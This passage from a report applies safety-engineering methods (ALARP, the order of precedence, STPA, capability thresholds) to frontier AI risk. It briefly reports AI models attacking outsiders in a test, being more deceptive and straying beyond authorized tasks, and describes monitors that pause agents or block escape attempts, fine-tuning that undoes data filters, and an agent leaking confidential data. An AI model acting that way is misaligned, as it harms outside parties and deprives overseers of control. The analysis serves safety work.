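Leveson's school also objects that nobody can check whether the people who supply subjective probabilities are good at estimating them, and that the numbers are falsely precise. Marais complains that analysts give failure rates to several decimal places when the underlying data are poor, and that they often hide how much their results depend on the prior they chose. Ziosi and colleagues add that numeric scores can hide uncertainty when people use them to compare quite different kinds of risk.

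Marais uses the Space Shuttle as an example. Official estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle went from 1 in 78 in 1988 to 1 in 90 in 1993 and 1 in 245 in 1998, then back to between 1 in 123 and 1 in 165 after a new study. Each time, analysts changed their assumptions and the parts of the flight they included, so it is hard to tell whether the estimates were improving. The program ended with a loss rate of 1 in 68, so anyone who took the 1998 figure literally was misled. Still, every estimate was within a factor of four of that rate, which is respectable for such a complicated machine. That accuracy would have been enough to warn an astronaut, but not to decide whether the Shuttle met a limit of 1 in 100.

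Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that some engineers they respect reject probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. They reply that these engineers recommend other practices because they believe systems built that way will have fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequencies and hard to settle without probabilities. They consider it a benefit of the method that a calculation can show that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a system. But a developer may not report such a result if its permission to release a product depends on the number.

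Imprecise probability, which uses a lower and an upper value, is a middle position between giving a single number and giving none. Aven and Zio (2011) list it among several alternatives to ordinary probability for risk assessment. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a certain design has a flaw. Somebody who puts the chance at exactly 10 percent would buy the ticket for anything under $10 and sell it for anything over $10. Somebody who can only say that the chance is between 2 and 20 percent would buy below $2, sell above $20, and decline to trade in between.

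The invented example of ten groups planning attacks shows how this affects a tolerance. With safeguards that fail 2 percent of the time, the risk came to 0.0004 per year, or 1 in 2,500. If each of the three guesses behind that figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the risk lies between about 1 in 67,500 and 1 in 93 per year. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 is inside that range, so the analysis cannot show whether the developer meets it, although the single figure of 1 in 2,500 would have looked like a clear failure.

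When the range of risk estimates includes the limit, a regulator needs a rule for deciding whether the model passes. Requiring the upper value to be below the limit is the safer choice, but it gives developers a reason to argue for narrow ranges, and the worst value that anybody considers plausible would largely determine the outcome. A strict Bayesian would argue that the developer has to either release the model or not, so it cannot decline to bet. But the developer can often wait and gather more evidence, and a wide range is a good reason to do so.

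The person who estimates a risk is usually not the one who makes the decision. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) consider this separation one reason to doubt that probability is a perfect way to represent a lack of knowledge. A probability of 1 in 2,500 may accurately state what a developer's analyst believes, but a regulator has no particular reason to share that belief. Aven (2010) therefore recommends that analysts always report a subjective probability together with the background knowledge and assumptions behind it. In the example, the analyst would report 1 in 2,500 per year along with the three guesses behind it, including the guess that ten groups make an attempt. An intelligence agency that knows of thirty such groups could then correct the estimate without having to trust the analyst's other judgments.

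## Eliminating a hazard or accepting a level of risk

Engineers can choose safeguards without knowing whether a risk is above or below a limit. They first ask whether a different design would eliminate the hazard, and they turn to guards, alarms and warning labels only if it wouldn't.

### The order of precedence

The US Department of Defense requires this approach in *MIL-STD-882E*, its safety standard for weapons and other military systems, whose current version dates from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). It ranks safeguards from most to least effective:

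1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt an accident.
4. Add warning devices that alert people to the danger.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Engineers call this the order of precedence. A contractor moves down the list only when the higher measures are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. If an accident could kill someone, the contractor should avoid relying on the fifth kind of measure alone.

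Contractors also rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. A hazard that could kill someone still counts as a "medium" risk when its probability is below one in a million. A hazard leaves the ratings only if it is removed, and training and warnings do not count as removal. An official may still accept the risk that remains, so the Department does not demand zero risk.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use a shorter list in *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for people who write safety standards. It puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. They use this order because protection built into a product will probably keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail, people get around them, and users don't always follow instructions.

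The same guide uses a tolerance. It defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Manufacturers must reduce risk until it reaches that level, but need not reduce it further if the first evaluation finds it tolerable. An engineer therefore uses the order of precedence to choose which measures to try first and the tolerance to decide when to stop. The two conflict when a product already meets the tolerance but a safer design is available.

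### As low as reasonably practicable

British law has a third rule, the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test, which nuclear operators have to meet and which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies to workplaces generally. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment against the National Coal Board. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

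A measure can therefore cost more than it is worth in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis and still be compulsory. HSE has no formula for how much more, but the margin grows with the risk. In most cases its inspectors compare the employer's precautions with recognized good practice rather than calculate anything. A new technology may have no recognized good practice, in which case the employer has to weigh the risk against the cost.

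ALARP is stricter than a tolerance because the employer cannot stop at a number while reasonable improvements remain. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the regulator HSE expects companies to adopt every reasonably practicable option, and does not accept a less protective one because it is much cheaper. But ALARP doesn't require employers to choose design changes over guards as such, and allows any measure that reduces the risk enough for its cost.

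### One machine under three rules

Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine that cleans metal parts with a flammable solvent. All the numbers here are invented. The fan that clears the vapor stops about once in 50 years, and a detector then cuts the power, but fails to do so on 1 occasion in 5,000. If every such failure kills one person, the risk is

0.02 × 0.0002 = 0.000004 per year

or 1 in 250,000. The tolerance is 1 in 100,000, so the machine passes.

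The manufacturer could instead build a machine that uses water and detergent, which cannot burn. Suppose this machine costs $200 more and both machines last ten years. Switching prevents 0.00004 deaths per machine, so each death prevented costs $5 million. If the regulator values preventing a death at $3 million, the cost is less than twice the benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate, so ALARP requires the switch. If the water-based machine costs $20,000 more, each death prevented costs $500 million, and the manufacturer can keep the solvent.

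| Rule | Safer design costs $200 more | Safer design costs $20,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 1 in 100,000 | May sell the solvent machine | May sell the solvent machine |
| ALARP | Must switch | May sell the solvent machine |
| Order of precedence | Must switch | Must switch, unless the price makes the design infeasible |

The word "infeasible" in the last cell hides a judgment about cost that the order of precedence does not settle.

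Suppose the detector gives false alarms and workers in 1 workshop out of 20 tape over it. The average risk rises to about 1 in 1,000 per year, a hundred times the tolerance, although the manufacturer's calculation was correct for the machine as sold. The water-based machine has no detector to tape over, but its hot water can scald, so the manufacturer still has to check the new design for other serious hazards.

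### Where AI safeguards fall

Placing AI safeguards in this order takes some judgment, because engineers developed it for physical products:

| Kind of measure | Parts washer | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Use water instead of solvent | Do not build a model with the dangerous capability |
| Reduce it by design | Use less solvent | Filter dangerous material out of the training data |
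| Add protective devices | Detector that cuts the power | Restricted access, refusal training, filters on requests and answers |
| Warn | Alarm | Monitoring that alerts the developer's staff to misuse |
| Rely on rules and training | "No smoking" sign | Usage policies |

The only certain way to eliminate a model's hazards is not to build it. Keeping the model private still leaves some hazards, since somebody could steal the weights or the model could do damage while the developer's staff are using it. If new dangers come to light, the developer can keep withholding a private model, but nobody can recall copies of published weights.

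### Filtering the training data

A less drastic option is to build the model but keep it from learning about the dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged about 8 percent of the documents, and they dropped all of these in the strict version. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored about half. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

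They then tested the models on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop noticeably.

The more important test was whether someone could restore the removed knowledge. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, or continue its training on a small set of chosen texts. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times better than models with the other safeguards. The knowledge also did not return when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid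 the main alternative.

But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how filtering training data works as models grow. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a reduction to only about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored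 near chance on medical exams. Compared with an unfiltered model, it did slightly worse on biology, the neighboring subject, but no worse on other subjects, and it learned to refuse medical questions more reliably.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers of biological models already filter training data. For example, the data for the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins only 36 percent as much as unfiltered models did. Their skill with other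 proteins grew as fast as that of the unfiltered models.

However, most of the loss was on the retrovirus family, and there was almost none on the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning also restored the lost performance, which for the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker has suitable texts and knows how to fine-tune a model.

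That attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the model's original training data. Filtering is thus much harder to undo than other safeguards, but a determined group with the weights could afford to undo it. In the military standard's terms, a hazard that anyone can restore for $100 is not eliminated. Filtering protects better when the developer keeps the weights, because outsiders can't fine-tune the model freely and would have to supply the missing information themselves. The experiments used small models and stand-in subjects, so they don't establish how much a filter would weaken a frontier model that can work out facts missing from its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviors.

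### Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. It gave the model to selected organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure important software under a program called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). According to the programmer Simon Willison, the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

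The restriction worked much like elimination for the public, who could not use the model. But the capability still existed, and safety depended on choosing the right partners and keeping everyone else out. Access control is therefore better classed as a protective device. It also does little about a model's own misconduct, as the UK AI Security Institute found when Mythos 5, a later model, attacked outsiders during the institute's test.

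Such restrictions tend to loosen over time. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a program that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer automatic blocks, in three tiers of access. That may be a sensible way to help defenders, but the developer has to vet each new user correctly.

### Filters, refusals and usage policies

Most current safeguards for frontier models are protective devices or rank even lower in the order. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers block suspicious questions and answers. Rathi and Radford describe current methods as largely "post hoc", because developers add them to a model that already has the capability. Refusal training changes the model itself, but it is closer to a protective device than to a design change, because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in place and users can get around it with clever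 prompts or, if they have the weights, by fine-tuning.

Filters on requests and answers work only if every request must pass through them, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the filters out. Filters also block useful work. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a split between developers who refuse broad categories of biology and those who allow more and risk helping an attacker.

A usage policy forbids dangerous uses and gives the company grounds to close an account, but a terrorist has no reason to obey it. Such a policy is the clearest example of a measure that would not be enough on its own under the military standard for a hazard that can kill.

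Developers also filter training data to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier companies had mentioned doing so, but none had said precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much of a company's protection comes from design.

### The case for design changes first

Leveson's school favors the order of precedence partly because an engineer can apply it without a probability. The manufacturer of the parts washer can see that water won't catch fire without knowing how often the detector fails. The military standard takes a similar approach to software, because the Department of Defense considers the probability of a software failure "difficult at best" to determine and impossible to base on historical data. Its engineers instead look at how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has, and they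 analyze and test the software more thoroughly when both are high. Software that can cause a death with no chance for anyone to intervene gets the most scrutiny, including analysis of its code. A developer of AI agents could adopt the same principle, but no one can yet read a model's weights as an engineer reads code.

The order depends partly on judgments about likelihood, because ranking design above guards assumes that guards fail more often. But that assumption comes from long experience with many kinds of machine, and applying the order doesn't require estimating the risk of a particular accident.

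Built-in measures also last longer. At Bhopal, managers could switch off the refrigeration to save money, but could not have switched off a design that stored much less of the chemical. Adding protection can even cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, melting part of the core. They consider redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe.

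This argument is weaker for AI. Filtering the training data is the closest AI equivalent of a built-in measure, and fine-tuning can erode its effect in less than a day. That effect still erodes more slowly than the effects of the alternatives, and a manager under pressure to release a finished model can't quickly reverse the filtering but could turn down an output filter in minutes.

### Useful and dangerous at the same time

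The main objection to elimination is that the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. Mythos Preview's skill at finding vulnerabilities helps people repairing software as much as people attacking it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations, so removing one damages the other. It proposes keeping the dangerous passages in the training data but putting a special marker in front of them.

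Leveson's definition of a hazard partly answers the objection. Just as aircraft are a hazard only when they fly too close together, a model that understands viruses is a hazard only if it helps an attacker make a virus. The developer has to keep attackers from getting that knowledge, which does not always require removing it from the model.

Researchers are trying to build that separation into the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), training steers dangerous knowledge into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer can then set to zero. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses separate modules for different capabilities, so that one training run could produce a public model that lacks a capability and a version for approved users that has it. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, the method came close to the results of filtering the data. O'Brien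 and colleagues suggest that a developer who filters the data could achieve something similar by letting only trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge.

### Weighing the cost

The drawbacks of eliminating a hazard can also outweigh the benefits, and supporters of the order of precedence have to account for this somehow. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that always putting safety first would mean never launching a spacecraft. In their view, how much risk to accept is a moral and political question that engineers can inform but not answer.

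ALARP is a way to weigh the cost of reducing a risk, but it depends on the same uncertain risk estimate. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the risk is between 1 in 67,500 and 1 in 93 per year, as in the example of ten groups planning attacks. The expected loss is then between about $15 million and $11 billion a year. A measure that removed the whole risk for $5 million a year would be worth adopting at any estimate in that range. One that cost $1 billion a year would cost nearly 70 times the expected loss at the low end of the range, but only about a tenth of it at the high end.

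A regulator can therefore require measures with small drawbacks even without an accurate estimate of the risk. Data filtering might qualify, since it takes less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, although the loss of useful knowledge may be a much larger drawback. For measures with large drawbacks, such as not building a model at all, the regulator needs at least a rough idea of the risk.

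Another objection is that someone else may supply the capability anyway. Willison supported the restriction on Mythos Preview but expected such abilities to spread before long. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models usually trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If so, withholding a model mostly delays the hazard rather than eliminating it. The delay is valuable if defenders use it, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

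### Where to stop

Critics can also ask when an engineer who avoids probabilities should stop eliminating hazards. Leveson wants engineers to take seriously anything that could plausibly happen in a system's lifetime, which for AI includes an enormous number of scenarios. A company that tried to eliminate all of them would never release anything.

Leveson replies that engineers can take a hazard seriously without buying costly controls for it. She objects to dismissing a hazard as too unlikely at the start of a project and never reconsidering it. Her example is Fukushima, where it was reasonable to build the sea wall to withstand the likely waves, but engineers should also have designed the plant so that water coming over the wall would not cut off all its power. For lesser worries, she thinks it is often enough to record the assumption that makes the hazard seem remote and check from time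 to time that it still holds.

This removes the threat of unlimited spending, but it doesn't determine how much a company should spend on each hazard. The company can start with the hazards that are cheap to control or that have no controls. After that, like the Shuttle's engineers with their thousands of waivers, it has to judge which of the remaining hazards are more likely.

### Marginal risk

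Many AI companies avoid both the fixed limit and the duty to eliminate by assessing marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk without it. If an attacker could find the same instructions with an ordinary search engine, a model that repeats them adds little danger, and withholding it would do little to protect anyone.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack without any AI is 10 in 10,000 per year. Two companies have equally capable models, and releasing either one raises the chance to 12 in 10,000. Releasing both raises it no further, because an attacker needs only one.

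| Model released | Total risk per year | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 in 10,000 | – |
| First company's | 12 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Second company's as well | 12 in 10,000 | 0 |

A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 on the total risk is useless here, because the world exceeded it before either company released anything. A tolerance on marginal risk would forbid the first release and allow the second, although the models are equally dangerous. Once both are public, withdrawing either one alone would not reduce the risk, so a marginal measure attributes the extra 2 in 10,000 to neither company.

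Marginal risk also fits the order of precedence poorly. The manufacturer of the parts washer can't defend its flammable solvent on the grounds that competitors use it too, because the solvent can still burn the customer. An AI company that followed the order strictly would remove the capability whatever its competitors did, even when removing it made nobody safer.

HSE also compares companies when it applies good practice, but it compares their precautions instead of their risks. A careless industry doesn't lower the standard, because a common habit counts as good practice only once HSE has accepted that it satisfies the law. An AI regulator could likewise ask whether a company's safeguards match the best recognized ones, and nobody would have to estimate what an attacker could have done without the model. In the two-company example, the regulator could also require both companies to add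 a safeguard at the same time that neither has much reason to add alone.

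## Capability thresholds in company policies read as safety constraints

Frontier AI companies mostly manage catastrophic risk through capability thresholds. In published policies, they commit to having safeguards Y in place if a model can do X. In Leveson's terms this is a conditional safety constraint, like the rule that the barrier at a railway crossing must be down whenever a train is coming. Railway staff can enforce that rule without estimating how many drivers would otherwise die, but someone or something has to detect the train, and the staff must not be free to suspend the rule on a busy day.

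An engineer could write a capability threshold as the constraint X → Y, where X means the model has a given capability and Y means the required safeguards are in place. A company violates the constraint only if X is true and Y is false, so it can comply either by adding the safeguards or by not building such a model.

### The three main policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, has four thresholds. They apply to AI systems that

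- could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- could replace the few experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons of this kind;
- have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI.

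For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. At the first threshold, it plans to keep its current protections, which include filters on requests and answers, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. It expects to meet the industry recommendation too, but doesn't guarantee it. At the fourth threshold, the recommendations are far more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

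Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create entirely new ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still judging models by these thresholds in September.

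Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no further measures. Reaching one calls for stronger security around the model's weights and safeguards on how people use it.

| Company | Who approves a release | Who may relax a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy | The same two people. If their argument depends heavily on the risk that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve |
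| OpenAI | The company's leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The leaders, if a competitor has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The board can overrule them |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic has made two firm promises to delay, both limited to models that cross its fourth threshold. If it is clearly alone in having such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. In the more likely case, where some competitors are careful and others aren't, it may pause but has not promised to.

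### Weaker and stronger versions

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the purest form of the constraint. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it set required safeguards for each capability level, and the company promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept risk "below acceptable levels". The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with the two columns. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

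That clearly weakens the promise to pause, but the company strengthened its reporting. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report. The company must get an outside review if a report covers a model above the fourth threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Employees can report violations anonymously. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full, although until July 2026 Anthropic had promised full access to all staff with ordinary clearance.

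OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework split safety experts. The company had previously said it would release no model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025), but it may now release a model with High capability if the safeguards are good enough. The old rule limited the risk remaining after safeguards, so it was a risk tolerance expressed in words. The new rule is a conditional constraint and isn't necessarily looser, because a highly capable model with excellent safeguards could have met both rules. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, welcomes the new attention to models misbehaving when the company's own staff use them. It mainly objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

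In September 2026, OpenAI proposed going further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company calls full safety cases "aspirational" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

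Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The latest requires better security against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, and adds a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but the governance section "thin", because the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

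### A control structure for an AI company

A constraint only works if a control structure enforces it. The policies describe most of the parts that STAMP would look for:

| Part | In an AI company |
|---|---|
| Controlled process | The model, its training and its use |
| Controller | The leaders who approve training and release, and automatic monitors |
| Control actions | Train, deploy, restrict access, pause |
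| Feedback | Capability tests, alignment tests, monitoring of use, incident reports, outside reviews |
| Process model | What the leaders believe the model can do and how well the safeguards work |
| Higher controller | The board, and in principle a regulator |

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and alignment tests check whether it behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's Risk Report is close to a written process model, because it collects the company's beliefs about each model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Company leaders approve the report and use it to decide whether to go ahead.

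Some controllers are programs. After security incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. An analyst using STPA would ask what a fast AI agent could do in the half hour that OpenAI's monitor allows. Anthropic's tool avoids that delay by blocking attempts before a person reviews them, but it only stops attempts that it detects.

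The table also shows an ambiguity in "if a model can do X". The railway's rule depends on whether a train is coming, but a company can only act on what it believes about the model. Anthropic acknowledges this by treating its threshold for automated research as crossed "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. A company that wrongly concludes that a model can't do X will leave out the safeguards and still think it has followed its policy. The accuracy of the company's process model therefore matters as much as the wording of the threshold.

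### STPA on a release decision

A small analysis of an imaginary company's release decision shows how such an error could arise.

**Hazard:** a member of the public can get substantial help from the model in making a biological weapon.

**Constraint:** the company must not give the public access to a model that is capable of such help unless working safeguards prevent it.

The control action is a hold, meaning that the company's leaders keep a model from the public. It can be unsafe in four ways:

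| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The leaders do not order a hold when they should | They release a capable model whose filters are easy to get around |
| The hold itself causes the hazard | They hold back a new version with better filters, so the public goes on using an old one that is just as capable |
| The hold comes at the wrong time | They order it after a partner has already put the model on its own website without the filters |
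| The hold ends too soon | They lift it on the announced launch date, before testers have checked the repaired filters |

The fourth step of STPA is to ask why competent people might do one of these things. Take the first row. The leaders release the model because their process model is wrong, and they believe it is below the threshold. The testers had given the model one attempt at each task. Suppose that it succeeds on 2 percent of attempts at the most dangerous one. A single attempt will nearly always fail, but a user who tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance of at least one success:

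1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Engineers then trained the model for three more weeks, which made it more capable, but nobody was responsible for repeating the tests. The report to the leaders omitted which version the testers had examined. With a launch date already announced, the leaders saw "below threshold" and approved the release.

Nobody in this scenario broke the policy, and no component failed. The analyst would turn each cause into a new constraint. Testers must allow as many attempts as a determined user would make. The model must be retested after any further training, reports must name the version tested, and someone outside the product team must have the power to stop a launch. The analysis doesn't give the scenario a probability, but these measures are cheap enough for the company to adopt without one.

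Parts of this have happened. In its October 2024 notes on its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some tests under its first policy lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, including giving it several attempts and keeping the best. One round of tests also finished three days late. Anthropic thought the danger was minimal, which is plausible for the models of 2024, but omitting those techniques would matter much more for a model close to a threshold.

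### STPA applied to an AI agent inside a company

Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* gives a longer analysis. He analyzed a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so other models and human auditors check its work. Mylius listed 18 hazards and examined one of them, in which the agent sends confidential data outside the company. He drew the control structure, found several unsafe control actions for each control action, and traced four of them to their possible causes.

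The causes were technical, human and organizational. A safeguard could contain a bug that nobody would notice, because there was no feedback on whether it had worked. An auditor could be open to persuasion. Security staff could detect a problem but lack the authority to shut the agent down if research managers objected. A conventional analysis of component failures would probably have missed the last cause, because everyone involved is doing their job.

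Mylius recommends STPA as a complement to capability thresholds. If a safeguard works only while the agent lacks some ability, the analysis shows where the company needs a threshold. Test results supply the process models. He recommends that companies start with one or two people working on a single danger. To show that this is manageable, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The defects they found suggested that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

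Mylius's study is a demonstration on a hypothetical system, without data from a real company. He compared his results with a sketch that was never meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it was not a hard test. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. He argues that qualitative analysis may suit frontier AI better than numbers because data are sparse and the worst events have no precedent.

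### Three delays without a risk estimate

The best evidence that these policies can work as constraints is that companies have delayed models without calculating the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. An engineer from Leveson's school would recognize the decision as enforcing a constraint, because the company withheld a model that didn't meet a condition for release.

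Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers do. Leveson would agree with much of that, though Amodei still uses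 the language of a tolerance when he talks about making risks very small.

Neither delay, however, resulted from a capability threshold. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of its behavior, and OpenAI did not cite its capabilities as the reason for the delay. Anthropic raised its standard though its policy did not require it to. Both cases support managing safety by constraints, but they are weaker evidence that "if X, then Y" rules bind a company that would rather go ahead.

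An earlier model, Astra, is closer to the pattern. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security for the company's research and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. The new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing, according to Constantin. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model at this level and needed stronger safeguards for release. The threshold evidently changed what the company did, and OpenAI didn't need to estimate how many attacks Astra would cause.

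But OpenAI also controlled how strict the constraint was. Version 2 of its framework did not specify what safeguards would be enough at the Critical level. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them, so the length of any halt depended on how quickly OpenAI could write a standard, and OpenAI would also judge whether it met that standard. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which is probably true but hard for outsiders to check.

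### Rules that a company can rewrite

An AI company can amend its own policy, unlike a nuclear operator bound by its license or an aircraft manufacturer bound by the rule against catastrophic single failures. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Its board approves changes after consulting the Trust.

Companies have sometimes changed a rule shortly before it would have applied. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, so that the standard no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people using the model without its filters, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats them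 than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic had an interest in the outcome and did not need anyone outside the company to accept it.

The definition of a threshold can move too. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified when AI counts as having dramatically accelerated AI research. The rate of progress has to double, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If models had been improving by a factor of 9 per year (measured in equivalent computing), doubling would mean a factor of

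9 × 9 = 81

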